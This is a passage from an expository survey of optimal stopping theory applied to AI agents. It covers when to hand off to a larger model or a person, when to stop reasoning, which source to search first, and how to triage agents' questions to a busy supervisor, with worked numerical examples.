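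Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The migration agent runs 2.9 tests on average, while an agent that fixed the number in advance and followed the majority would need five to get the same error rates. In most easy cases the migration agent stops after two passes, and it runs more tests only when the results are mixed.

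*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) credits Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) with solving the version in which the agent has a prior belief and each observation reduces its utility. The boundaries stay constant in that version too, because an agent with a given belief faces the same decision however many tests it has already run. With a deadline, the decision also depends on how many tests remain. When the agent was limited to two tests, it gave up after one failure instead of two. The boundaries also assume that the tests' accuracy is known and fixed, so an agent that doesn't notice the tests becoming less accurate will make more errors than it planned for.

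### Unknown stakes and difficult problems

Fudenberg and colleagues study an agent that, unlike Wald's, doesn't know how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. To choose between two options, it watches a noisy signal whose average drift equals the difference in their value. As it watches, it learns both which option is better and by how much, but each unit of time reduces its payoff by a fixed amount.

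Suppose the migration agent must choose between two new database systems and runs speed tests on both. If it knows that one is twice as fast but not which, fifty runs with nearly equal results are due to chance, and it should keep testing. If it doesn't know how much their speeds differ, the same fifty runs suggest that the systems are about equally fast. Choosing the slower one would make little difference, so the agent should pick either and stop testing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that in this second case, the range of accumulated evidence in which the agent should continue shrinks toward zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent testing.

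If an agent needs the same amount of evidence to stop at any time (constant boundaries), its accuracy doesn't depend on how long it took to decide. If it needs less evidence as time passes (narrowing boundaries), its quick decisions are more accurate than its slow ones, because it stops early only on strong evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues find this second pattern in a 2010 experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which people chose between pairs of items and were faster on average when they picked the item that people chose more often. But they also prove that any boundary is optimal for some schedule of penalties for delay. An operator who doesn't know those penalties therefore can't tell from an agent's timing alone whether it stops at the right time.

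*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) studies how difficulty affects decisions in Wald's problem with known payoffs. A problem is harder when information arrives more slowly relative to the noise. As difficulty increases, accuracy always falls, but the expected time to a decision first rises and then falls. Decisions are quick in easy problems because the answer is soon clear, and in very hard ones because more evidence would improve the decision too little to justify the wait.

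The pattern is the same for the migration. With tests that are 99% accurate, the agent runs one and follows the result. With 80% tests, it runs 2.9 on average. With 55% tests, it runs none and hands off at once, because no single test is worth its cost of 2, even when the agent's belief is exactly at the threshold of 0.8. As test accuracy falls, the chance of choosing the option that turns out to be cheaper drops from 99% to 94% to 30%.

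An immediate hand-off can mean that the agent found the task easy to judge or that it found it hopeless. Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty instead by paying slightly more for one of the options and seeing how much the choices shift. They shift more in harder problems, where the decision maker is less sure which option is better. The time spent rises and then falls with difficulty only if the decision maker recognises how hard the problem is. A decision maker with the same evidence threshold for every problem always takes longer on harder ones, so it spends the most time on problems where extra time helps least.

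### When the best time is hard to compute

Backward induction was easy for the migration because one number, the belief, summarised all the results so far. *When to Stop?* (Reches, Kalech and Stern, 2011) considers an agent that must choose among several candidates, such as stocks, whose values depend on events at known future dates. The agent knows the probability of each outcome, and waiting carries a penalty. The paper proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly.

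The proof starts from one of those problems, satisfiability, which is the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Reches and colleagues turn each variable of the formula into a fair coin flip that affects one candidate, and add a safe candidate. They set the payoffs so that waiting for all the flips beats taking the safe candidate only if some combination of flips makes the formula true, so deciding whether to wait also determines whether the formula can be true.

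*Decision Making with Dynamic Uncertain Events* (Kalech and Reches, 2015), a longer version of the work, explains why the problem is difficult. If each of m candidates depends on an event with k possible outcomes, there are k to the power of m combinations to consider. Ten database systems, each awaiting a review with three possible verdicts, produce 59,049 combinations on a single date, and each can lead to more on the next.

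Reches and colleagues offer a faster rule. For each future date, the agent calculates the expected payoff from stopping on exactly that date and taking whichever candidate then looks best, minus the cost of waiting. If any date beats stopping now, the agent waits. In their example with two candidates, stopping now is worth 66.3 and waiting until the last date is worth 66.7, so the agent waits. They call the rule pessimistic because it undervalues waiting by leaving out plans whose stopping date depends on what happens. An agent using the rule therefore waits only when the best policy would also wait, but it may stop too early.

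The pessimistic rule leads to such a mistake in the migration without a cap on tests. After one failure, an agent that had to fix the number of further tests in advance would do best with two, for an expected loss of 21.3. Handing off has an expected loss of 20, so an agent following the pessimistic rule hands off. The best policy is to keep testing, because the agent can stop after one more failure, which lowers the expected loss to 19.5. In this case the mistake adds only 0.5 to the expected loss.

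Kalech and Reches add an optimistic rule, which overvalues waiting and never stops before the best policy would. An agent that runs both rules should wait if the pessimistic one favors waiting and stop if the optimistic one favors stopping. The right choice is uncertain only when the pessimistic rule favors stopping and the optimistic rule favors waiting. In simulated stock markets, the pessimistic rule did much better than the optimistic one when the cost of waiting grew linearly or faster, and in most of those cases its decisions were not significantly worse than the optimum. When the cost grew more slowly, the optimistic rule was slightly better.

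### Handing off partway through an answer

A language model also receives evidence while it writes an answer. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens give some indication of whether the answer will succeed. In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Shaikh studies when a small model should abandon an unfinished answer and hand off to a larger one. Most systems that combine two models choose between them before the answer begins or after it ends.

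The small model starts from its usual success rate and adds the evidence from each token to a running sum, as in Wald's test. Shaikh assumes that the signals are independent once the truth is fixed, but in real models they are correlated. Unlike Wald's test, the rule has only one boundary, because a model that has become confident still has to finish writing. At each step, it can only continue or hand off.

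A simple rule compares handing off now with finishing the answer and never handing off. Shaikh calls this the myopic rule. The model should hand off if its belief is below

q − (hand-off cost ÷ error cost) + (remaining steps × cost per step ÷ error cost),

where q is the larger model's chance of being right. At the last step this is the threshold for a single decision. Suppose the migration agent is still writing its plan, with ten steps to go at a cost of 1 each. With a perfect engineer, it should hand off below 0.9, compared with 0.8 when the plan is finished, because handing off now also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

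The myopic rule leaves out the option of handing off later. This option can be valuable because the next signals, such as the result of a test run, may change the decision, and waiting for them may do little harm. The Bellman equation includes this option value because it counts the loss from continuing as the loss from the next step plus the expected loss from the best choice afterwards.

Shaikh compared a myopic threshold with thresholds from backward induction in a simulation of 40,000 questions with 40-token answers. The small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a hand-off and 0.002 for each token. At the first token, the myopic threshold was 0.828, above the starting belief of 0.6 that the small model was right, so the model handed off 62% of questions almost immediately. The backward induction thresholds rose only from 0.02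 to 0.08 during the answer, so the model handed off only when it was nearly certain to fail. The threshold then jumped to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence was coming.

| Policy | Questions handed off | Accuracy | Computation and hand-offs | Total, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Backward induction | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

A constant threshold tuned on the same simulation had a total cost of 0.153, so a well-chosen simple rule captured nearly all of the benefit. Both policies were more accurate than the larger model alone, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this. The simulated larger model is right equally often on easy and hard questions, which makes any system that leaves the easy ones to the small model look better than it should.

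The main theorem is that, at each step, the best policy hands off whenever the belief is at or below a threshold for that step. The proof works backwards from the last step. A higher belief now makes higher beliefs later more likely, which lowers the expected loss from continuing, while the loss from handing off stays the same. So as the belief rises, continuing can switch only once from being worse than handing off to being better.

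The threshold can move in either direction over time. Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that it always rises, but retracted this after finding counterexamples. When he raised the cost of a token to 0.02, the threshold was about 1 for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 0.20 near the 37th and then rose again. When many tokens remain at that cost, the model should hand off at once. Near the end, little computation is left to save and one more signal is worth having.

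### The cost of a wrong belief

These thresholds are best for a model with accurate beliefs. Shaikh bounds the extra cost when the model's estimate differs from the correct belief. If the model uses the myopic threshold, the extra cost is at most

error cost × average gap between the estimate and the correct belief.

In the migration, an agent whose beliefs are off by 0.1 on average loses at most 10 per decision. This simple bound holds because the two options are equally good at the myopic threshold, so a small error in belief can cause only a small loss. At any other threshold, the bound needs an extra term. In Shaikh's example, the threshold at the end of an answer is 0.5, the correct belief is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51. The model continues when it should hand off and loses 0.26, although its belief is off by only 0.02. The thresholds from backward induction differ from the myopic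 ones, so the simple bound doesn't apply to the policy that performed best.

The bound doesn't compare the benefits of better calibration and a better decision rule, though Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more. In the simulation above, where the beliefs were exact, switching from the myopic rule to backward induction cut the total loss by nearly a quarter. Inaccurate beliefs can do more damage than the myopic rule did there. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed off only 37% of questions, down from 47%, because the answers that most needed handing off looked safe.

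An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell which plans to hand off, for example if it gives every plan a 0.7 probability of being right and 70% of them are. Shaikh therefore recommends training on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score penalises an agent for failing to tell good plans from bad ones as well as for poor calibration.

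### A test on programming tasks

The preprint's first version contained only theory, simulations and three predictions about real models. The revised version tests two of those predictions on 257 short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Running each program against the task's own tests showed whether it was correct.

The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one solved 80.9%. But of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, the larger one solved only 54, or 56%. Using 80.9% as q would therefore greatly overestimate how often a hand-off succeeds on the tasks that need one. Even a system that handed off exactly the tasks the small model failed could solve only 83.3% of all the tasks.

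Shaikh predicted that the belief would become more informative as the answer went on, and measured this by the chance that a successful answer gets a higher belief than a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing. That chance rose from 51% near the start to 76% at the end. The uncertainty of individual tokens was less reliable. Between about a quarter and just over half of the way through, it stopped separating successful answers from failed ones and briefly did worse than guessing. The accumulated belief stayed informative through this stretch because it kept the earlier evidence.

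Shaikh also predicted that handing off mid-answer would beat other ways of choosing between the models at equal cost. Shaikh compared it with letting the small model finish and then handing off its least confident answers. To solve about 75% of the tasks, the mid-answer system generated 14,841 tokens and the other system 21,273. The mid-answer system handed off 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Its total was slightly below what the small model generated on its own, because stopping answers early saved more tokens than the larger model added. This count treats tokens from both models as equally expensive. At realistic prices the hand-offs would not be free, although stopping early would still avoid wasted work by the small model. Shaikh did not test a further prediction, that handing off mid-answer would also beat choosing a model before the answer begins.

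Shaikh didn't test the third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, on real models, so it remains unconfirmed. The experiment used a constant threshold and running averages of the signals, so it supports the general idea of handing off in mid-answer but doesn't test the value of backward induction. It was run once, with one pair of models on one set of tasks.

### Handing off single steps

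In Shaikh's model a hand-off is final. An agent on a long task could instead hand off one difficult step and then resume the task. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and MiniGrid, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

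The best measure of uncertainty tested was the average negative log probability that the small model gave to the tokens of its action. Uncertainty about the action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty about the reasoning that led to it. For that comparison, GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model, labeled 2,411 steps as right or wrong, because the environment has no answer key for individual steps.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of the tasks on its own and 80.8% when it handed off about 15% of its steps to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%, a difference too small to show that the combination is better. Handing off steps at random, with the same target number of calls, reached 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the large model occasionally, and using the uncertainty signal to choose when to hand off added about 4 points. On MiniGrid, the combination reached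 95%, compared with 85.5% for the small model alone and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

In ALFWorld, most hand-offs came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further down a wrong path. By then the large model has to repair earlier mistakes, and each call costs more because it has to process a longer history. A rule that accounted for future steps, as backward induction does, could avoid both problems by handing off earlier, but it would need to predict from the early steps that a task was going wrong.

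The threshold in *ReDAct* is also the same no matter how much harm an error could do. Piatrashyn and colleagues set it so that the small model would make an average of five calls per task on 100 practice tasks. A database agent with such a threshold would treat a doubtful command to list the tables the same way as an equally doubtful command to delete them. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of action would require estimating how much damage each kind could do.

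### Stopping a line of reasoning

More thinking can't help when a question lacks a necessary fact. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often continue anyway and then guess. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (ICML, a machine learning conference), Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of missing information in the text of the reasoning. They compared how four models reasoned about maths problems with and without some of the information removed, and collected 102 phrases that signal missing information, such as "impossible to determine".

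One of Xie and colleagues' two stopping rules uses the gaps between these phrases. Suppose the average gap is 500 tokens on complete problems. After 5,000 tokens, the model should have produced about ten phrases, and the rule stops it if it has produced so many more that chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation treats the gaps as independent, which they call a working approximation.

The other rule limits the chance of stopping on a complete problem. Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and it stops if this density exceeds a threshold. The threshold is based on the highest density reached in each complete problem in a practice set. With 99 practice problems and a permitted false-stop rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of the 99 values. If a new complete problem comes from the same source, its highest density is equally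 likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. Because the rule is calibrated on the highest density, this limit covers all the repeated checks together.

This guarantee resembles Wald's α, since it limits one kind of error. But the rule needs no belief, no costs and no examples of incomplete questions, which are hard to collect because users can leave out information in so many ways. In return, it offers no guarantee about how many incomplete questions it will catch. Across 12 models, with thresholds set on one collection of maths problems, the results on four test sets were:

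| Test set | Complete problems stopped by mistake | Incomplete problems stopped | Tokens saved on incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 41.1% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| MMLU (maths) | 2.6% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Only GSM-MC resembles the problems used to set the thresholds, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the other three datasets, but false stops stayed low on them. A simple limit on reasoning length did much worse, stopping 20.7% of the complete problems in MiP, where even answerable questions need longer reasoning. Detection was low on UMWP because models often finished those problems in fewer than 250 tokens, before the first check.

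Telling the models to answer only if confident had little effect on three of the four test sets, so the models' written doubts did not usually lead them to stop on their own. Both rules work only if a model writes down its doubts, so a model that confidently fills in a missing figure will not trigger either one. Xie and colleagues let the operator decide what happens after a stop. If only the user knows the missing fact, the agent should ask for it, because a larger model given the same incomplete question would also have to guess.

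## Searching for an answer or asking a busy person

In the sequential tests above, every observation concerned the same plan. An agent may instead have several places to look for something it needs, each with its own resource requirements and chance of success. It then has to decide where to look first as well as when to stop.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem, now known as Pandora's box problem, in 1979. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) surveys the work that followed. In Weitzman's version, each source holds a payoff that the agent can see only after paying to inspect it. The agent knows the probability of each possible payoff at every source, and the payoffs are independent. It can inspect the sources in any order, stop at any time and take the best payoff it has found. It aims to maximise that payoff minus the total cost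 of its inspections.

### Which source to inspect first

Suppose the migration agent needs a script that converts customer records to the new format. Source A is an archive of past projects, which holds an ideal script worth 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Searching it takes effort equivalent to 10. Source B is a library of general-purpose scripts, which holds one worth either 30 or 50 with equal probability. Searching it takes effort equivalent to 4. The agent should start with A, even though A yields 20 − 10 = 10 on average and B yields 40 − 4 = 36.

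To see why, imagine that the agent already holds a payoff z and considers inspecting a source with payoff v and cost c. The inspection gains it v − z if v is larger than z, and nothing otherwise, because the agent can keep what it has. The inspection is worth its cost if

E[max(v − z, 0)] > c.

The left side falls as z rises, so at some value of z the two sides are equal. That value is the source's reservation value σ:

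E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c.

For A, only the payoff of 100 can be an improvement, so 0.2 × (100 − σ) = 10 and σ = 50. For B, only the payoff of 50 exceeds σ at the solution, so 0.5 × (50 − σ) = 4 and σ = 42.

Under Weitzman's rule, the agent inspects the sources in order of reservation value, highest first. It stops once its best payoff so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every source it hasn't inspected. Here it starts with A. With probability 0.2 it finds the script worth 100 and stops. Otherwise it goes on to B, which yields 36 on average after its cost. The expected result is

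−10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 36 = 38.8.

If the agent starts with B and finds a script worth 30, it should still search A. If it finds one worth 50, searching A and stopping are equally good. Starting with B gives an expected result of 38, the same as always searching both. Starting with A is better by 0.8 because it avoids the deduction of 4 for searching B in 20% of cases.

In Weitzman's own, more extreme example, one box costs 15 to open and pays 55 or 100 with equal probability. A second costs 20 and pays 240 with probability 0.2, or nothing otherwise. The first box has a higher average payoff, a lower cost, a higher minimum and less variance. But its reservation value is 70, compared with 140 for the second, so the agent should open the second box first. Finding it empty does little harm because the agent can still open the other one.

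The rule is also easy to compute. Ten sources can be inspected in more than 3.6 million orders, but the agent only needs to calculate ten reservation values, each of which depends on a single source.

### Why the sources must be independent

A 2016 proof by Kleinberg and colleagues clarifies the role of independence. Its logic can be explained with an imaginary investor who pays for every inspection and, if the agent takes a source's payoff, keeps any part of it above the source's reservation value, σ. By the definition of σ, the investor breaks even on average if the agent takes every payoff above σ, and loses money if the agent sometimes passes one up.

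The agent now inspects for free, but it can get no more from a source than that source's reservation value. A is worth 50 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and B is worth 30 or 42, which averages 36. The agent's best choice is to take the larger of the two, which gives an average of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 36 = 38.8. Since the investor never profits on average, no way of searching can beat 38.8 in the original problem. Weitzman's rule achieves this average because an agent following it always stops and takes a payoff that is above the reservation value of the source it has just inspected.

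The investor's terms are fair only if what the agent finds at one source doesn't change the probabilities at another. Suppose the archive holds the ideal script only when the library's script is worth 50, perhaps because both depend on how well the old system was documented. Each source on its own has the same probabilities as before, so the reservation values are still 50 and 42. But finding a script worth 50 in the library now raises the chance of success in the archive to 0.4, and finding one worth 30 lowers it to zero.

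The agent should now start with the library. If it finds a script worth 30, it should stop. If it finds one worth 50, it should also search the archive, for an expected 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 60. Starting with the library has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 − 4 = 41, compared with 36.8 for starting with the archive. Weitzman's rule gives the wrong order and the wrong stopping advice, because the agent should continue after the better result and stop after the worse one.

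An agent that searches documents will often find correlated sources, since many pages copy the same original. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Chawla and colleagues (2020) showed that an agent that learns about correlated sources from samples may need exponentially many samples to come close to the best policy. Chawla and colleagues therefore compared their method only with policies that fix the order of inspection in advance. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) found that a generalised form of Weitzman's rule stays within a constant factor of the best fixed-order policy when the goal is to minimise total cost. No efficient method can guarantee a constant factor when the goal is to maximise the payoff minus the costs.

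The probabilities must also be accurate. If the probability that the archive holds the script is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the archive's reservation value falls from 50 to 33, and the agent should search the library first. An agent without these probabilities has to learn the reservation values from past searches.

Weitzman also required the agent to inspect a source before taking its payoff. Without this requirement, the agent would do better to search the archive first and, if that failed, use the library's script without inspecting it. The expected result would rise to −10 + 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. But Fu and colleagues (2023) proved that finding the best policy for this version is NP-hard when there are many sources, although efficient methods can come close to it.

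### A model that learned to stop inspecting

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, tested language-model agents on Weitzman's problem and ten other kinds of decision task. For each task, they sampled a mathematical problem and solved it. A language model then turned the problem into a scenario, such as restocking a warehouse, gave the agent tools, and hid some of the numbers until the agent looked them up. Because the solution was already known, a program could score the agent's result without a human or model judge.

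They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, on 2,200 such environments about inventory, delivery routes and negotiation. The training did not include Weitzman's problem. In one test environment with 14 options, the original and trained models both found the same leading option early, with a payoff of 93.29. The original model still inspected all 14 options, at a total cost of 134, and ended with a net payoff of −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and ended with a net payoff of 66.29.

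The six inspections it skipped would have cost 107, or about 18 each. Under the reservation-value condition, an inspection at that cost is worth making only if the expected improvement on 93.29 is more than 18. The trained model's reasoning was similar. It wrote that it would need to find something dramatically better and that this seemed unlikely.

Shen and colleagues offer this pair as an illustration, and the average results are much weaker. Across 100 environments of this kind, the mean score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, the smallest gain among the eleven families. In a related task, where the agent sees options one at a time and can't return to one it has passed, the score rose from 0.350 to 0.767. These figures come from one training run and one evaluation seed.

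The scoring also makes the search result hard to interpret. A score of 0 means doing no better than an agent that inspects everything and takes the best option. A score of 1 means doing as well as an agent that knew in advance which single option to inspect, which no real search can match consistently. In the archive and library example, an agent that follows Weitzman's rule scores 1 when the archive holds the script and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.2. An agent that inspects only the library averages 0.8, even though its expected result is lower, at 36 instead of 38.8. A low average score is therefore weak evidence that a model searches poorly, and a higher one doesn't prove that it searches better.

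In another pair of traces, the trained model inspected more than the untrained one. The agent had to choose items to stock over seven periods, and could look up an item to see its true profits. The untrained model looked up four of the eight items, started buying and scored 0. The trained model looked up all eight before planning its purchases and scored 1.

The untrained model mostly had trouble acting, at least on the five problem families that Shen and colleagues also presented in writing. It scored 0.962 when it saw the whole problem in text and could use Python, but only 0.204 on the same problems through tools, or 0.231 if it was given all the hidden numbers at the start. After training, it scored 0.815 through tools. Shen and colleagues did not test Weitzman's problem in written form, so it is unclear whether the untrained model could have worked out when to stop if asked directly.

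### Searching again or asking

An agent sometimes needs a fact that only a person knows for certain, such as whether the company wants to keep the records of former customers. An old email might contain the answer, or the agent could ask the manager, who is often busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice. In each period, the agent can search the records, do parts of the task that don't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the person a question at the start of any period, and it keeps the task after asking.

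Searching the same records repeatedly is a case where one result changes the probability of the next. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, whether or not the answer is there. Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer is not there.

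For an agent that has no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. One determines when to ask. The other determines when to stop searching while a question is waiting for an answer. If the person is unavailable in the current period, another search is worthwhile only if

q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ a) > cost of a search,

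where a is the probability that the person is available in any period. The average wait is 1/a periods, so the expression in brackets is what the agent expects to save if the search succeeds.

In their numerical example, p is 0.6 and both α and a are 0.5. An answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. A successful search therefore saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving from it |
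|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 |

Once the agent has asked a person, it should keep searching while it waits for a reply, but stop after five failed searches, because a sixth would save less than its cost of 0.1. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person, which is separate from the cost of the answer. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, it searches longer than an agent that has already asked, because a successful search would also avoid the interruption.

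### Other work and withdrawn questions

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner rather than put it off. They compare two agents that can each search usefully only once, with a probability of 0.5 that the records contain the answer. Each interruption, answer and period of delay carries a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time.

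The first agent only has to find the missing fact. Its expected cost is 3.1 if it searches first and asks only if the search fails, and 3.3 if it asks immediately, so it should search first. The second agent also has one period of other work left. Searching first has an expected cost of 3.6, because even a successful search leaves that work undone. Asking immediately has an expected cost of 3.55, so it should ask. If the person is available, the agent works while they answer and finishes in one period. If not, it searches.

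The second agent should therefore ask at once, and the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent can work while it waits for an answer, but not while it searches.

This plan requires the agent to be able to withdraw the question if the search succeeds. If the agent's software doesn't allow searching after a question is sent, asking at once has an expected cost of 4 and searching first has an expected cost of 3.6, so the agent should search first. Being able to withdraw the question lowers the best expected cost by 0.05. Compared with searching first, it reduces the cost of delay by 0.75 and of searches by 0.05, but adds 0.5 for interruptions and 0.25 for answers.

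A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask questions would reject the policy with the lower expected cost here. That policy's advantage is small and disappears if the cost of an interruption is set slightly higher. In a wider set of cases with repeated searches, withdrawal always lowered the best expected cost, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average depending on the setting. It also increased the number of answers the person had to give in 19% to 40% of cases.

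### Several agents and one person

A person who supervises several agents can become a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees described competing requests from agents and built tools to triage them. A natural way to triage is to score each question by features of its own task, such as urgency, and answer the highest-scoring question first. Weitzman's reservation value is a score of this kind, and Dahiya and colleagues (2022) derived such a score for an operator who assists several robots.

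No such score always gives the best order when agents can also search for themselves. In the proof's example, the person can answer one question per period, and each agent has at most one useful search. The penalty is 0.1 for an answer, including the interruption, and 0.01 for a search.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4 | 75% |
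| Ordinary | 1 | 10% |
| Minor | 0.5 | 0% |

With only the urgent and ordinary tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first while the other agent searches. This gives an expected loss of 6.10, compared with 6.135 if the person answers the ordinary question first. Once the minor task is added, it is better to answer the ordinary question first, which gives an expected loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65.

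The minor task can't be finished without the person. If the person answers the urgent question first, the search for the ordinary task will probably fail, and two tasks will still need an answer. If the person answers the ordinary question first, the search for the urgent task will probably succeed, and the person can then help with the minor task. The urgent and ordinary tasks are the same in both situations, so any score computed from each task alone would rank them the same way in both and be wrong in one.

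Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random groups of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% of groups and changed the best decision in 0.8%. Giving each task a score can therefore work well in practice, even though no scoring rule is always right.

### Pricing the person's time in pairs

Backward induction can compute the best policy for a whole group of tasks, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead find exact solutions for each task alone and for each pair. For each pair, they calculate how much more the two tasks cost when they share one person than when each has its own, and call this difference the pairwise price of shared attention.

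Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait for answers. Delay costs 4 per period for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the agent with the higher delay cost first. The other then waits two more periods on average, which adds 2 to the pair's total cost. The pairwise policy estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by summing their separate costs and the added costs for all pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

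Wang and colleagues compared this policy with the optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. They also tested three simple rules and a single-task policy, which plans for each task as if no other task needed the person's time.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
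| Single-task | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

The single-task policy already achieves most of the improvement over the simple rules by properly weighing searching, working and asking within each task. For such small groups, the pairwise prices add little on average, but they prevent some serious mistakes. As the group grew from four tasks to 48 in simulations, the pairwise policy's saving over the single-task policy rose from 2.3% to 12.1%.

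The policy requires estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, its average cost across a set of four-task cases was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in one case its cost was 10.3% above. Both figures come from underestimating the person's availability, an error that did less harm to the single-task policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the pairwise policy has a cost of at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed any more, but they have no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed.

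They then had agents running on gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, carry out the work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been told. It could look for the limit in a packet of documents that included outdated versions and drafts, or get it from a scripted "person" who always answered correctly. The average costs for groups of four tasks were:

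| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Single-task | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy made the most difference when the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost. For one agent alone, a search cost 1.5 and succeeded with probability 0.24. A successful search saved 0.5 for the answer and 4 for the average wait, so the expected saving was about 1.1. The agents therefore never searched under the single-task policy. They did search under the pairwise policy, because a successful search also freed the person for the other three agents. The average saving was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2% over only ten groups of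 tasks. The mathematical model predicts a saving of 9.4%, so the result is plausible despite the small sample.

The policies, rather than the language model, determined when to search or ask. The model's agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and always recognised whether a packet contained the limit. The experiment therefore tests how well the policies coordinate reliable agents. It doesn't show whether a language model would ask at the right time if it controlled that choice, or how carefully a busy person would answer.

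### Taking a task back

In this model, the agent withdraws a question only if it finds the answer itself. It never gives up on a person who doesn't respond, partly because it isn't allowed to act on a guess and so has no fallback. The person is also available with the same known probability in every period, so a long silence doesn't change how much longer the agent should expect to wait.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) modelled transfers of control that can be revised later, so an agent can hand off a decision and take it back if no response comes. Their model accounts for uncertainty in people's response times and for the effect of slow responses on the rest of a team.

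The migration example shows when this is worth doing. Suppose the agent, with its belief of 0.7, has handed off to the perfect engineer, and each hour of waiting adds 1 to the loss. Handing off has a loss of 20, and taking the task back and migrating has an expected loss of 30, so a response from her reduces the expected loss by 10. If she responds in any given hour with probability 0.5, however long she has been silent, another hour of waiting reduces the expected loss by 5 and adds 1, so the agent should keep waiting.

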